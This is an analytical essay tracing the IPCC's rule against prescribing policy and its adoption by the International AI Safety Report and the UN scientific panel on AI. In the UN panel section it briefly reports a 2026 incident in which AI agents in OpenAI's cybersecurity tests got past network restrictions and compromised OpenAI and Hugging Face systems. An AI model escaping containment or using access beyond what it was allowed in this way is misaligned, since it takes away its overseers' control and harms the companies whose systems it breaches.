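# Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive: scientific assessment from the IPCC to the International AI Safety Report

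## What the rule asks and where it came from

In a scientific assessment, a panel of experts reviews the existing research on a public question and reports to the people who have to decide it. The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up in 1988. Its members are governments, its authors are unpaid experts, and it has completed six full assessment reports. The IPCC's rule is that these reports should inform policy decisions without recommending any. Two bodies that assess artificial intelligence, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI, have since adopted the rule. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) presents the IPCC's process as a guide for AI researchers who want to advise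 governments.

*Origin and Design*, Skodvin's history of the IPCC's founding, follows earlier historians in tracing expert assessment to the nineteenth century, when vaccination was one of its main subjects. By their definition, which Skodvin adopts, an assessment reviews what experts know about a specific problem, judges "the quality of the available evidence", and offers findings relevant to a solution.

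Assessment differs from research, which produces new findings. In a statement on its procedures, the IPCC (2010) said that it does no original research. Its authors read published work, including work that goes against the dominant view, and summarize it in a few key messages, each with a stated level of confidence. The fourth report involved 450 lead authors from 130 countries, 800 other contributors, and more than 2,500 reviewers, who submitted over 90,000 comments. This work still requires judgment about which studies deserve weight and how sure a reader can be of the result.

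Assessment is also different from advice. A doctor assesses the evidence when she tells a patient that an operation succeeds nine times in ten, and gives advice when she tells the patient to have it. A panel's assessment could include both. Târziu (2024), in *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?*, points out that panels can conduct assessments in many ways. The IPCC leaves out advice because it has a rule against it.

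### Relevant, neutral, prescriptive

The rule has several wordings, which differ in meaning. The formal one is in paragraph 2 of the principles that govern the panel's work, which the IPCC (1998) approved in Vienna and has amended several times since. It says that reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", though authors may have to discuss, objectively, technical or economic facts that bear on how a particular policy would be applied. The paragraph does not use the word "prescriptive". In a February 2010 statement, issued amid a public row over a mistake about Himalayan glaciers, the IPCC gave its goal as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive information" and left out neutrality. Around the time of the fifth report, in 2013 and 2014, the panel's website combined all three terms, describing the IPCC's work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive"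 (quoted by the philosophers Brown and Havstad in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, 2017).

Suppose a government is considering a carbon tax. The sentence "A tax of 50 dollars a tonne would cut national emissions by about a fifth in ten years" (the figures are invented) is policy-relevant because it bears on the government's decision. "A tax fixes the price of emissions and lets the quantity vary, while a cap fixes the quantity and lets the price vary" is policy-neutral because it favours neither measure. "The government should introduce the tax" is policy-prescriptive.

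A text without prescriptions can still be biased. A report could spend ten pages on the benefits of the tax, never mention a cap, and leave readers leaning towards the tax, even if every sentence were true and none recommended anything. An editor can find most prescriptions by searching a draft for the word "should", but checking for neutrality requires judging what the report as a whole includes, omits and stresses.

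Relevance and neutrality are also in tension. The finding that a tax would cut emissions by a fifth is useful to a minister because it counts in favour of the tax. A report whose findings didn't count for or against any option would be perfectly neutral, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a policy.

### Probabilities from the panel, values from the government

The main argument for the rule starts from the gap between "is" and "ought", which philosophers usually credit to David Hume. Statements about how the world is do not by themselves imply what anyone ought to do. For example, "the tax would cut emissions by a fifth" does not imply that the government should introduce the tax. That conclusion also requires a judgement that a cut of a fifth is worth what the tax would cost. This is a value judgement, which climate scientists have no special authority to make, whereas an elected government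 has at least been chosen by voters.

A panel can come quite close to prescribing a policy without doing so. For example, the statement "To cut emissions by a fifth, the government would need a tax of at least 50 dollars" is conditional and leaves open whether anyone should want the cut.

Decision theory gives the same division of labour a more exact form. In the standard account, the best option *a* is the one with the highest expected utility:

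EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over every outcome *o* that might follow. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the government picks option *a*, and U(*o*) is how good or bad it would be. Under the rule, the panel supplies P and governments supply U.

In an invented example, a government could require companies to hold a licence before they sell a risky technology. The rule costs 5 units and cuts the chance of a serious incident from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Both ministers in the table accept these figures and differ only on how bad an incident would be.

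| | Minister A: an incident costs 200 units | Minister B: an incident costs 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the licensing rule | 10% × 200 = 20 | 10% × 50 = 5 |
| Expected loss with it, including its cost | 5 + 4% × 200 = 13 | 5 + 4% × 50 = 7 |
| Decision | adopt | reject |

The drop of six percentage points is worth 12 units to Minister A and 3 to Minister B, and each puts the burden of licensing at 5. Neither is mistaken about the science. A panel that wrote "the evidence justifies licensing" would have taken Minister A's side on a question that the evidence does not bear on. It could instead report that licensing is worthwhile for anyone who puts the harm of an incident above about 83 units (5 divided by 0.06). This is another conditional statement, and it is more useful to a minister than the probabilities alone.

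Brown and Havstad criticize this picture of science as the home of facts and policy as the home of values. They call one version of it the linear model, say that the IPCC has traditionally followed something like it, and cite the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. for the view that it works only where the science is fairly certain and people share the same values. The example suggests that Pielke's view is half right. A single report served both ministers even though they do not share values, but it could not bring them to agree. Even a licensing system that removed the risk entirely would save Minister B only 5 units, exactly what it costs, so better research on how well licensing works would never give B a reason to prefer it. People who expect an assessment to end a political dispute often expect more than the P side of the formula can provide.

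A more awkward problem is that the two sides of the formula are harder to separate than the notation suggests. Somebody has to choose the outcomes, and decide what counts as "a serious incident", before anyone can estimate their probabilities. The cost of 5 units puts the expense to companies and the harm to victims on one scale, so if the panel's economists supply that number, they have already done part of the minister's job. The panel must also decide how much evidence it needs before it prints "4 per cent", which depends partly on how much harm an error would do (philosophers call this inductive risk). In *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, a case study for people thinking of copying the IPCC, Pearce and Mahony report the complaint that avoiding value questions has made the IPCC's reports less useful, above all on how to cut emissions and adapt to warming, where facts and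 values are hardest to separate.

All of this leaves Hume's gap open, and Minister B's refusal is still consistent with every finding in the report. But it does mean that keeping the two kinds of judgement apart takes work, and that a panel can fail to do so without using the word "should".

### From recommendations to the rule

Climate experts were at first willing to recommend policy. In 1985 an international group of scientists met in a personal capacity at Villach, Austria, and concluded that the first half of the 21st century could bring a greater rise in global temperature than any in human history. They urged scientists and policymakers to start exploring policies together. Workshops at Villach and Bellagio in 1987 proposed limits, including a maximum warming of 0.1°C per decade. In June 1988 a conference in Toronto called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent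 from their 1988 level by 2005.

Agrawala, who had worked as an analyst for the panel, criticized the ceilings in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (1997). He considered the scientific basis for general thresholds doubtful even ten years later. He also thought that whether to call a given amount of warming "tolerable" or "dangerous" was "clearly a value judgment scientists were not qualified to make".

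These early recommendations were also politically weak because governments had taken no part in producing them. According to Agrawala, Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, wanted to move straight to a climate treaty and wrote to the US Secretary of State to press for action. American agencies disagreed. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments involved in an assessment first. The White House thought the evidence inconclusive and any response likely to be expensive. They compromised on an "intergovernmental mechanism" for assessing the science. This gave the sceptics more time, but it also made an eventual treaty more likely because governments would have helped produce the findings. The IPCC's design came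 from that compromise far more than from any theory about facts and values.

UN member states first asked for "a comprehensive review and recommendations" through the IPCC, on subjects that included possible response strategies and elements for a future climate convention. They made the request in the General Assembly resolution *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), which grew out of an initiative by Malta. The IPCC set up three working groups, one to assess the science, one to assess the impacts and one to formulate response strategies. Britain chaired the first, the Soviet Union the second and the United States the third, through Frederick Bernthal of the State Department.

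Bernthal's introduction to his group's findings, in the IPCC's *Policymaker Summary of Working Group III* (1990), contains an early and clear statement of the rule. He wrote that the group had the technical task of laying out the options "as fully and fairly as possible". It was not there "to select or recommend political actions", which was a matter for policymakers and treaty negotiators. He conceded that the information "might tend to suggest one or another option".

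Two pages later the recommendations begin. Industrialised countries "should adopt domestic measures to limit climate change". Governments "should prepare for more intensive action", and the summary lists steps they should take now. Talks on a convention "should start as quickly as possible". The group made these recommendations even though, as it admits in the same few pages, nobody had yet assessed the economic costs and benefits in detail.

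The working group was never purely a panel of scientists, so it would be unfair to say that scientists were overstepping their role. Skodvin describes it as an arena for pre-negotiation at a time when governments had no other place to discuss a climate treaty. She thinks it may even have helped the other two groups by drawing politics away from the science while the IPCC was still young and easy to influence. She also cites research showing that the United States used the chair to advertise its own domestic measures and to suggest that nothing further was urgent. So those who wanted more action were not the only ones with the power to recommend.

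Developing countries had reason to dislike the arrangement. According to Agrawala, only 14 countries from outside the OECD, a group of rich industrialised states, took part in the IPCC's first plenary session in 1988, rising to 48 in 1990. Pearce and Mahony recount that several developing countries feared the West, which dominated climate science, would use the panel to dictate the terms of climate policy. India was among those that wanted to take policy negotiation out of the IPCC altogether.

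In 1990 the General Assembly set up a separate Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee to draft the treaty that became the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The negotiators now put their questions to the IPCC from outside it, and the committee's 1991 report has a heading for requests for the panel's scientific and technical advice. The IPCC went back to assessment, now with a promise of neutrality. It changed the brief of its third working group in 1992, and the group's next report, in 1995, covered the economic and social dimensions of climate change.

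This history supports the rule for a reason that doesn't depend on Hume. Even if scientists were excellent judges of what governments ought to do, a country with hardly any climate scientists would have good reason to object if a panel of other countries' experts and officials made the choice for it. When Stephen Schneider, an American climatologist, doubted whether another assessment was worth the trouble, Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, answered that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own people had played no part. The rule limited what the panel could do to such countries while they were still outnumbered on it.

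It is uncertain who first used the phrase "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The idea is already in Bernthal's 1990 introduction. Agrawala came close to the wording in 1997, when he wrote of the panel's attempts "to abstain from policymaking and yet be policy relevant". The 1998 principles refer only to neutrality. By 2010 the IPCC was using the full phrase without explaining it.

### Whether "neutral" misleads

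Of the three terms, "neutral" has caused the most trouble. Brown and Havstad argue that even the sentence in which the IPCC declares itself neutral is not neutral, because governments negotiated it to limit the panel's influence on the bargaining over climate policy. Their evidence for that motive is thin, a single unnamed source with knowledge of the negotiations, but the events of 1990 make it believable. Their broader case rests on procedures that the IPCC publishes. Governments help to plan the reports, nominate authors, review drafts and approve the summaries line by line. Newspapers then present the result as the findings of a body of scientists. Brown and Havstad compare this to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to police it, because political actors shape a text that keeps the authority of science.

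They think the politics is unavoidable, but they object that the IPCC presents the process as free of values, and that the public can't hold a panel to account for choices it denies making. They want scientists to state which values went into their judgements.

The argument is stronger as a criticism of how the panel describes itself than as proof that the reports take sides. When oil exporters and low-lying islands both have to accept a text, it may well end up favouring neither, which is one ordinary meaning of "neutral". Brown and Havstad also overstate how far the negotiation reaches. They describe it as covering the full reports line by line, but Agrawala is clear that governments review the long underlying reports without approving them line by line.

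*Neutrality, Relevance, Prescription, and the IPCC*, an article announced in Brown (2017), calls the IPCC's claim to neutrality seriously misleading and argues that misunderstandings of it have damaged the panel's work and image. It still looks for a sense of neutrality that the IPCC could defend as a goal and that matches what the panel does.

Such a sense has to be fairly modest. The IPCC tells governments that something needs doing about climate change and describes a range of things they might do, but it does not tell them which to choose. On this reading, the panel is neutral among responses but not about whether to respond. Lidskog and Sundqvist, in *Political Context*, describe the panel similarly, as a strong scientific voice for "the necessity of climate policy and action" that stops short of firm political advice.

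"Necessity" is already an "ought", so it brings in a value. Nearly every government professes to share that value, having signed a convention whose stated aim is to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, so a panel that relies on it is not imposing its own preference. But this neutrality depends on an agreed goal, and a panel whose governments had agreed on none could not claim it. It also covers only the options chosen for the report. A 2025 working paper from the German policy institute SWP calls the IPCC policy-neutral "in principle" and adds that the panel's symbolic power helps to legitimise courses of action. An option left out of the report gets no such help, even if the report treats the others fairly.

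## How the AI panels adopted the rule

The climate convention gives the IPCC a goal that nearly every government has accepted, but AI has no equivalent treaty. Governments still gave their AI panels the IPCC's rule, and did so at an earlier stage. The IPCC published recommendations in 1990, before it settled on neutrality, while both AI bodies had the rule in writing before their authors began drafting.

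### Why the founders looked to the IPCC

People were asking for an "IPCC for AI" before either AI panel existed. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued for one in the *Financial Times*. About two weeks later, ministers and company heads met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, where Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international report on the state of AI science. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said the idea was inspired by the way governments had set up the IPCC "to reach international science consensus".

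Consensus mattered to Sunak because he thought the world had until then lacked any shared understanding of AI's risks. He was also proud that the United States and China had both signed a statement about those risks, after some people had said he shouldn't even invite China. He gave no reason for keeping recommendations out of the report, but it may have been that he had invited both countries. They could accept a summary of research that left regulation to them much more easily than they could agree on what the regulation should be.

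The UN also wanted such a panel to help countries take an informed part in talks on AI, whatever their level of technical development. Bert Bolin gave a similar reason for the IPCC. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, all member states receive the panel's assessments at the same time for this purpose. A country without AI experts benefits only if it can trust that the panel isn't arguing for somebody else's policy.

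Later proposals differed over who should do the work. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, argued that no single body could do all of it. It proposed that the UN, with its nearly universal membership, lead broad assessments while an independent group of experts studied the risks in more depth. Governments have ended up with roughly this division, and the AI Safety Report now has a narrower scope to fit beside the UN panel. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* would give the lead to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Researchers might trust their own conference more than any ministry. But developing countries would have the same complaint they had about climate assessments, that their own people had played no part in them, and a promise not to recommend policy would only soften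 that complaint.

### The AI Safety Report

The rule was in the International AI Safety Report's founding statement of 2 November 2023, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Under the statement, the report "will not make policy or regulatory recommendations" but will help to inform policymaking at home and abroad. The authors were to summarize the best existing research and identify priorities for more, so they could still tell governments what to study. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work, with a panel of government nominees to advise him.

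Three months later the rule became more demanding. The principles in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) require reports to be "neutral on policy issues" as well as free of policy recommendations. This combines the IPCC's formal wording of 1998 with the Bletchley ban on recommendations. Neutrality is harder to achieve than avoiding recommendations, and the principles offer no test for it. But authors are also asked to evaluate evidence impartially and present disagreements among experts objectively, which should help.

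More than 70 experts contributed to the interim version, which Bengio's team delivered to the Seoul summit in May 2024. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), a post on his website introducing the report, Bengio wrote that "as requested, it does not make policy recommendations". "As requested" presents the rule as a condition set by governments rather than one the scientists chose. In his list of the report's main takeaways, Bengio wrote that the decisions of societies and policymakers would shape AI and that "we should take advantage of our collective agency" as soon as possible. Although this is an urgent call to act, it is hard to name a policy that it favours over another.

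The first full report followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. The UK government's web page for it, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), first states that the report "does not make policy recommendations" and then, in the next paragraph, makes the weaker claim that "it does not recommend specific policies". Bengio's team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with the field.

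The statement of independence in the second full edition, from February 2026, contains only the weaker version. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write there that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations", and elsewhere that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses "any particular policy or regulatory approach". Neither passage includes the 2024 promise of neutrality.

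Taken literally, the word "specific" loosens the rule, because a report that makes no *specific* policy recommendations could still tell governments to regulate AI without saying how. The executive summary contains a sentence of roughly this kind, which says that "risks must be effectively managed" if the world is to realise AI's full potential. The statement is mild and conditional, but it does call for action.

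One adjective is weak evidence of a change in position, though. The word was already on the 2025 web page, a few lines from the unqualified version, and whoever wrote that page apparently saw no difference between the two. The 2026 wording may simply be more accurate, because Bengio and colleagues devote about fifty pages to managing the risks of AI, and nobody could write those pages without implying that the risks need managing.

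The rule against prescribing policy does not apply to the politicians who introduce the International AI Safety Report, and their recommendations are not the report's own. In his foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, writes that gaps in the management of AI risks "must be addressed alongside innovation" and calls fair access to computing power and data essential.

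### The UN panel

The UN took longer and involved many more governments. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and with it decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An advisory body to the Secretary-General, which was free to recommend policy, had proposed both. The Assembly set out the details on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The panel is to produce "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", plus thematic briefs as it sees fit. Its scope excludes military uses of AI.

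The negotiators seem to have had little trouble with the rule. A draft that the United Nations (2025) published in June already contained the phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". By August the negotiators had added "evidence-based" before "scientific assessments" and let the panel report on its work to the General Assembly twice a year instead of once, but they had not changed the phrase.

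Read literally, "non-prescriptive" rules out more than the IPCC's "not policy-prescriptive". Advice to companies on how to test their models, or to funding agencies on which research to support, is prescriptive even if no government has to change a law. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has adopted the narrower phrase. Its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, describes the panel's work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", the same wording the IPCC used in 2010. The report also calls the panel's mandate "strictly scientific, non-political", which goes beyond anything in the resolution.

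The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General chose the members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, so membership is spread across countries far more evenly than AI computing power is. According to the panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent.

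At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio as co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio therefore leads both AI assessments. Two of the senior advisers to the 2026 AI Safety Report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel, whose first report cites the AI Safety Report as evidence. Because of these overlaps, agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent bodies would be.

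The members finished their preliminary report in under four months, in time for the first Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. A comprehensive report is due in 2027. In the press release for the launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted António Guterres, the Secretary-General, urging all leaders to use the evidence "to act together, and without delay". Guterres is not a member of the panel and was free to make this appeal, but journalists received it in the same document as the findings.

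*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, applied the rule to a current case in September 2026. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had got past network restrictions and compromised parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its web page, the brief reviews practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options for decision-makers, "rather than issuing recommendations".

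The accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), repeats that the panel's reports are non-prescriptive. It also quotes panel member Qinghua Lu, an Australian engineer, as saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's news service covered the brief in a story that Global Issues republished as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The headline misdescribes the brief, but someone who had read only the press release could fairly have written it.

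In November the panel issued another brief, on how countries can build up their ability to use AI. According to *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a listing by UNIN, a network of UN staff who work on innovation, the brief finds that there is more than one way to do this and is meant to help states decide which "best suit their priorities". The rule is much easier to follow here because countries want different things from AI, which gives the panel an obvious reason not to choose for them. After a security breach, nearly every reader wants to keep AI systems under control, so "to keep control, new safeguards are needed" sounds like a recommendation even though it is only a conditional statement.

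### What the AI panels copied and what they left out

| | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | World Meteorological Organization and UN Environment Programme, 1988 | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023, with Britain commissioning the work | UN General Assembly, by a decision of 2024 and a resolution of 2025 |
| Authors | Unpaid experts, several hundred for a full assessment | A chair and a team of more than 30 writers, with over 100 experts contributing | 40 members whom the General Assembly appoints |
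| Rhythm | One full assessment every six to seven years | An interim version in 2024, full reports in 2025 and 2026, two updates in late 2025 | One report a year, with thematic briefs in between |
| Wording of the rule | "should be neutral with respect to policy" (1998); "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (2010) | "will not make policy or regulatory recommendations" (2023); "neutral on policy issues" (2024); "does not make specific policy recommendations" (2026) | "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" (2025); "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (2026) |

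Both AI bodies copied the IPCC's most visible features. Their authors come from many countries, review existing research instead of doing their own, report disagreements, and leave the policy choice to governments. But neither body gives governments the control they have over the IPCC and its summaries. Bengio has the final say over the wording of the AI Safety Report, and the UN panel's findings do not need UN approval.

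Governments argued hard over this last point. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating its experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. In the 1980s, American agencies had insisted on a role for governments in climate assessment. Both sides agreed more easily on keeping out the big technology companies, although Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for American ones. The resolution also did not settle who would write the panel's rules of procedure. At the IPCC, that is the job of a plenary of all member states.

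The founders also did not adopt the IPCC's slow pace. According to Oweke, the long cycle gives reviewers time to examine drafts thoroughly, and the UN panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Speed affects the rule as well as the quality of the science. An IPCC assessment takes years and rarely appears while a particular decision is being made. The September brief appeared about two months after the incident it examined, while world leaders were gathering in New York. That timing made it more relevant to policy than most assessments, but it also made readers more likely to take it as a call for action.

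The founders also could not have copied the IPCC's relationship with treaty negotiators, who put questions to it from 1991. The UN's AI panel reports to a Global Dialogue that meets for up to two days a year and has no treaty to draft. The resolution gives the Dialogue some aims, including helping AI serve the UN's development goals and narrowing the digital divides between countries. These aims are the closest thing the panel has to an agreed goal, and they are broad enough to fit almost any AI policy.

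The rule therefore matters more for the AI panels than for the IPCC. Governments that give up the power to approve the text have only the panel's promise not to recommend policy and the option of withdrawing their support. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* named the United States among the backers in January 2025, but the United States is not on the list of countries with nominees on the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. No government can remove a recommendation from the UN panel's next report, but under resolution 79/325 the General Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether the panel's mandate continues.

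## Choosing the questions, the terms and the measures

A panel can push policy in one direction before it writes any findings, through the choice of which subjects the report will cover, how to define its central terms and what units to measure harm in. These choices don't tell a government what to do, so a panel can make them without breaking the rule against prescribing policy. But each makes some policies look more pressing than others, and evidence alone can't settle any of these choices.

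### What goes in and what stays out

The first full AI Safety Report, in January 2025, covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The second, in 2026, dropped these topics, as Bengio and colleagues disclose in a footnote. It focuses on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

Bengio's foreword gives two reasons for narrowing the report's scope, a change he says followed extensive consultation: high uncertainty at the frontier makes a careful review especially valuable there, and a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN panel. Elsewhere the report cites the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit, because it stressed the dangers of the most advanced systems. But the declaration also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so it would have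 supported the old scope about as well.

The point about uncertainty is sound, but the evidence is also uncertain on subjects away from the frontier. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists the environment among the subjects on which the evidence is uneven or insufficient, because nobody measures AI's use of energy, water and minerals in a standard way across its whole life cycle. If uncertainty were the test, the AI Safety Report would have kept environmental impacts. Its scope must also reflect a judgement about which uncertain harms would be worst, and that is partly a value judgement. The narrower scope was also meant to complement the UN panel's work, but when the 2026 edition appeared, the panel's members had not yet met or decided what to cover.

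The definition of "emerging risks" doesn't determine the report's contents either, since another team could have applied it and chosen different topics. The 2026 edition has sections on jobs, on human autonomy, and on crimes that don't need an especially advanced model, such as fraud and making intimate images without consent. Bias, meanwhile, appears in the newest models as well as in old ones.

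The narrower scope probably makes the report more useful to an official preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered pathogens, but it is less useful to a data-protection regulator or an illustrator whose drawings helped to train an image generator. It also keeps attention on the few firms that build the most capable models, so a firm that sells biased hiring software has less to fear from the 2026 edition than from the previous one.

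This dispute began before the second edition. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describe how it divided the Paris summit of February 2025. The hosts had moved the agenda away from frontier risks and towards the benefits of AI and who gets them. People who wanted commitments on advanced AI were disappointed, and complained that the organisers had not invited Bengio to present his report in the official programme. Long-standing critics of the frontier focus were glad to discuss the energy use of large models, bias, and poor performance outside the English-speaking world. The two camps could have agreed on all the facts and still disagreed about which topics deserved the summit's time.

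The UN panel has a wider brief because the General Assembly asked it to cover opportunities as well as risks. Its July report says that AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and that this saved patients' sight because a care network was already there to treat them. The members still had to choose what to cover. They write that they focus on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and how pressing a risk is depends on whom it threatens.

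The panel had no choice about covering military AI, because governments had ruled it out, and did so more firmly with each draft of the resolution. The second draft before the UN General Assembly mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that had created the panel. The third, of 24 June 2025, stated that the resolution itself "focuses on" AI outside the military. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* highlighted this addition. By 17 July negotiators had changed "focuses on" to the stricter "limited to", which the final text kept. None of these texts gives a reason for the exclusion. The closest thing to one is that the Compact was already limited to civilian matters.

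The exclusion suits states that are building military AI, because the panel won't review the evidence on what they build. Without it, those states might have refused to create the panel. But the panel won't be able to tell an army lawyer or a humanitarian organisation how often such systems pick the wrong target.

In practice, the limit depends more on who uses the technology than on the technology itself. The July report describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine remotely with two malformed packets. Military hackers could exploit it as easily as a criminal gang could, but the panel may discuss only the gang's use. Likewise, the report lists the use of chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors as a gap in the evidence and treats military use as outside the mandate.

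### When warming becomes dangerous

Even when nobody disputes a panel's scope, some of the words it has to use both describe and judge. Climate assessors have struggled with the word "dangerous" since governments signed the UN climate convention, which commits them to preventing dangerous human interference with the climate. Scientists can estimate what happens to coral reefs or harvests at a given temperature, but whether that is dangerous depends on how much people care about reefs and harvests, and on how much risk they will accept.

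A chapter of the IPCC's third assessment report, published in 2001, included a diagram meant to help governments judge what counts as "dangerous" climate change without defining the word for them. People soon called it the "burning embers". It has five columns, one for each "reason for concern": threatened ecosystems and communities, extreme weather, the uneven spread of harm between regions, total damage worldwide, and abrupt large-scale changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Height stands for the rise in global average temperature. Each column is white at the bottom, where little or no harm is expected, and passes through yellow to red as the expected harm becomes serious or widespread. A reader can pick a temperature and look across to see which columns have turned red.

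The authors blurred the colours on purpose, to show that they had used their own judgement in combining uncertain regional studies into global estimates. They meant to supply judgements of fact and leave the judgement about danger to policymakers. But somebody had to decide how much damage turns yellow into red, which cannot be determined by measurement.

Government reviewers criticised the diagram and its chapter for opposite reasons. On the 2001 draft, a reviewer for the United States objected that merely implying there was enough scientific knowledge to inform a judgement about danger came too close to prescribing policy. Other reviewers thought the diagram put the onset of danger far too late. An American reviewer found the updated chapter for the fourth report much too normative and close to "theological". A German reviewer wanted far more discussion of 2°C of warming, which was becoming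 the accepted political threshold.

Criticism from both sides does not prove that a text is in the middle. The American reviewer asked that the chapter avoid the question of danger, which would have suited any government that wanted no limit on warming. The German reviewer asked that it describe the limit European governments already favoured. Doing so need not be prescriptive, since a minister considering a 2°C limit has good reason to ask what the world would look like at 2°C. But giving one temperature special attention helps to make it the standard.

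The argument came back in 2014, by which time governments had formally adopted 2°C as a goal and were considering 1.5°C. A draft of the figure for the fifth report related the embers much more closely to both temperatures. At the meeting where governments approved the summary, Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines so that the figure would appear scientifically neutral. A dotted line across the embers at 2°C adds only emphasis, since anyone can find 2°C on the scale. But governments had chosen that emphasis themselves, and a line marking a goal they had agreed on amounts to a conditional statement that if this is the limit, these are the harms that remain. Without the lines, the figure might look more neutral, but it would be less useful to the governments that had set the goal.

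AI assessment also has terms of this kind. In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" for cases where people are unable to reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Which cases count depends on how strictly "reliably" is read. Someone who certifies aircraft would apply it very strictly and might say that control of AI agents is already gone, while someone who ships office software might accept a failure every few weeks. The same evidence could therefore show loss of control to be a common condition or a rare emergency.

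States know that a lot can depend on a definition. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion. Most other states wanted to remove it, and some warned that it could create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property without killing anyone. Bruun and colleagues conclude that these seemingly technical disputes come from states' interests in which weapons a future agreement would leave out.

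### Whether the UN panel defined the builders out of AI

In July 2026 the UN panel faced a similar accusation over its definition of AI, the most basic term in its report. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the definition leaves out the people who build AI. He calls the result "the system from nowhere", in which models appear as independent operators, cut off from the companies that set their goals. He expects the omission to spread into the policies of countries without AI researchers of their own, because they may rely on the panel for all they know about AI.

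He supports this by comparing the definition with earlier ones from the OECD, whose wording many governments have borrowed, and from the European Union's AI Act. The definitions differ most in what they include about objectives and design.

| Definition | Where objectives come from | Whether anyone designs the system |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Systems "are designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
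| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Not mentioned; systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| UN AI panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; systems "perceive, learn and act" |

Salvaggio is right about the wording. The UN panel's definition contains no mention of designers or objectives. People appear in the next sentence, but only as the source of the texts and images from which models learn.

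Omitting the words "human-defined" from the definition doesn't necessarily free anyone from responsibility. The EU's AI Act also omits them but still places duties on companies. The July report mentions one of these, providers' duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. In a law, the definition determines which systems are covered, and other articles determine who is responsible for them. A scientific report can also treat the definition and responsibility separately.

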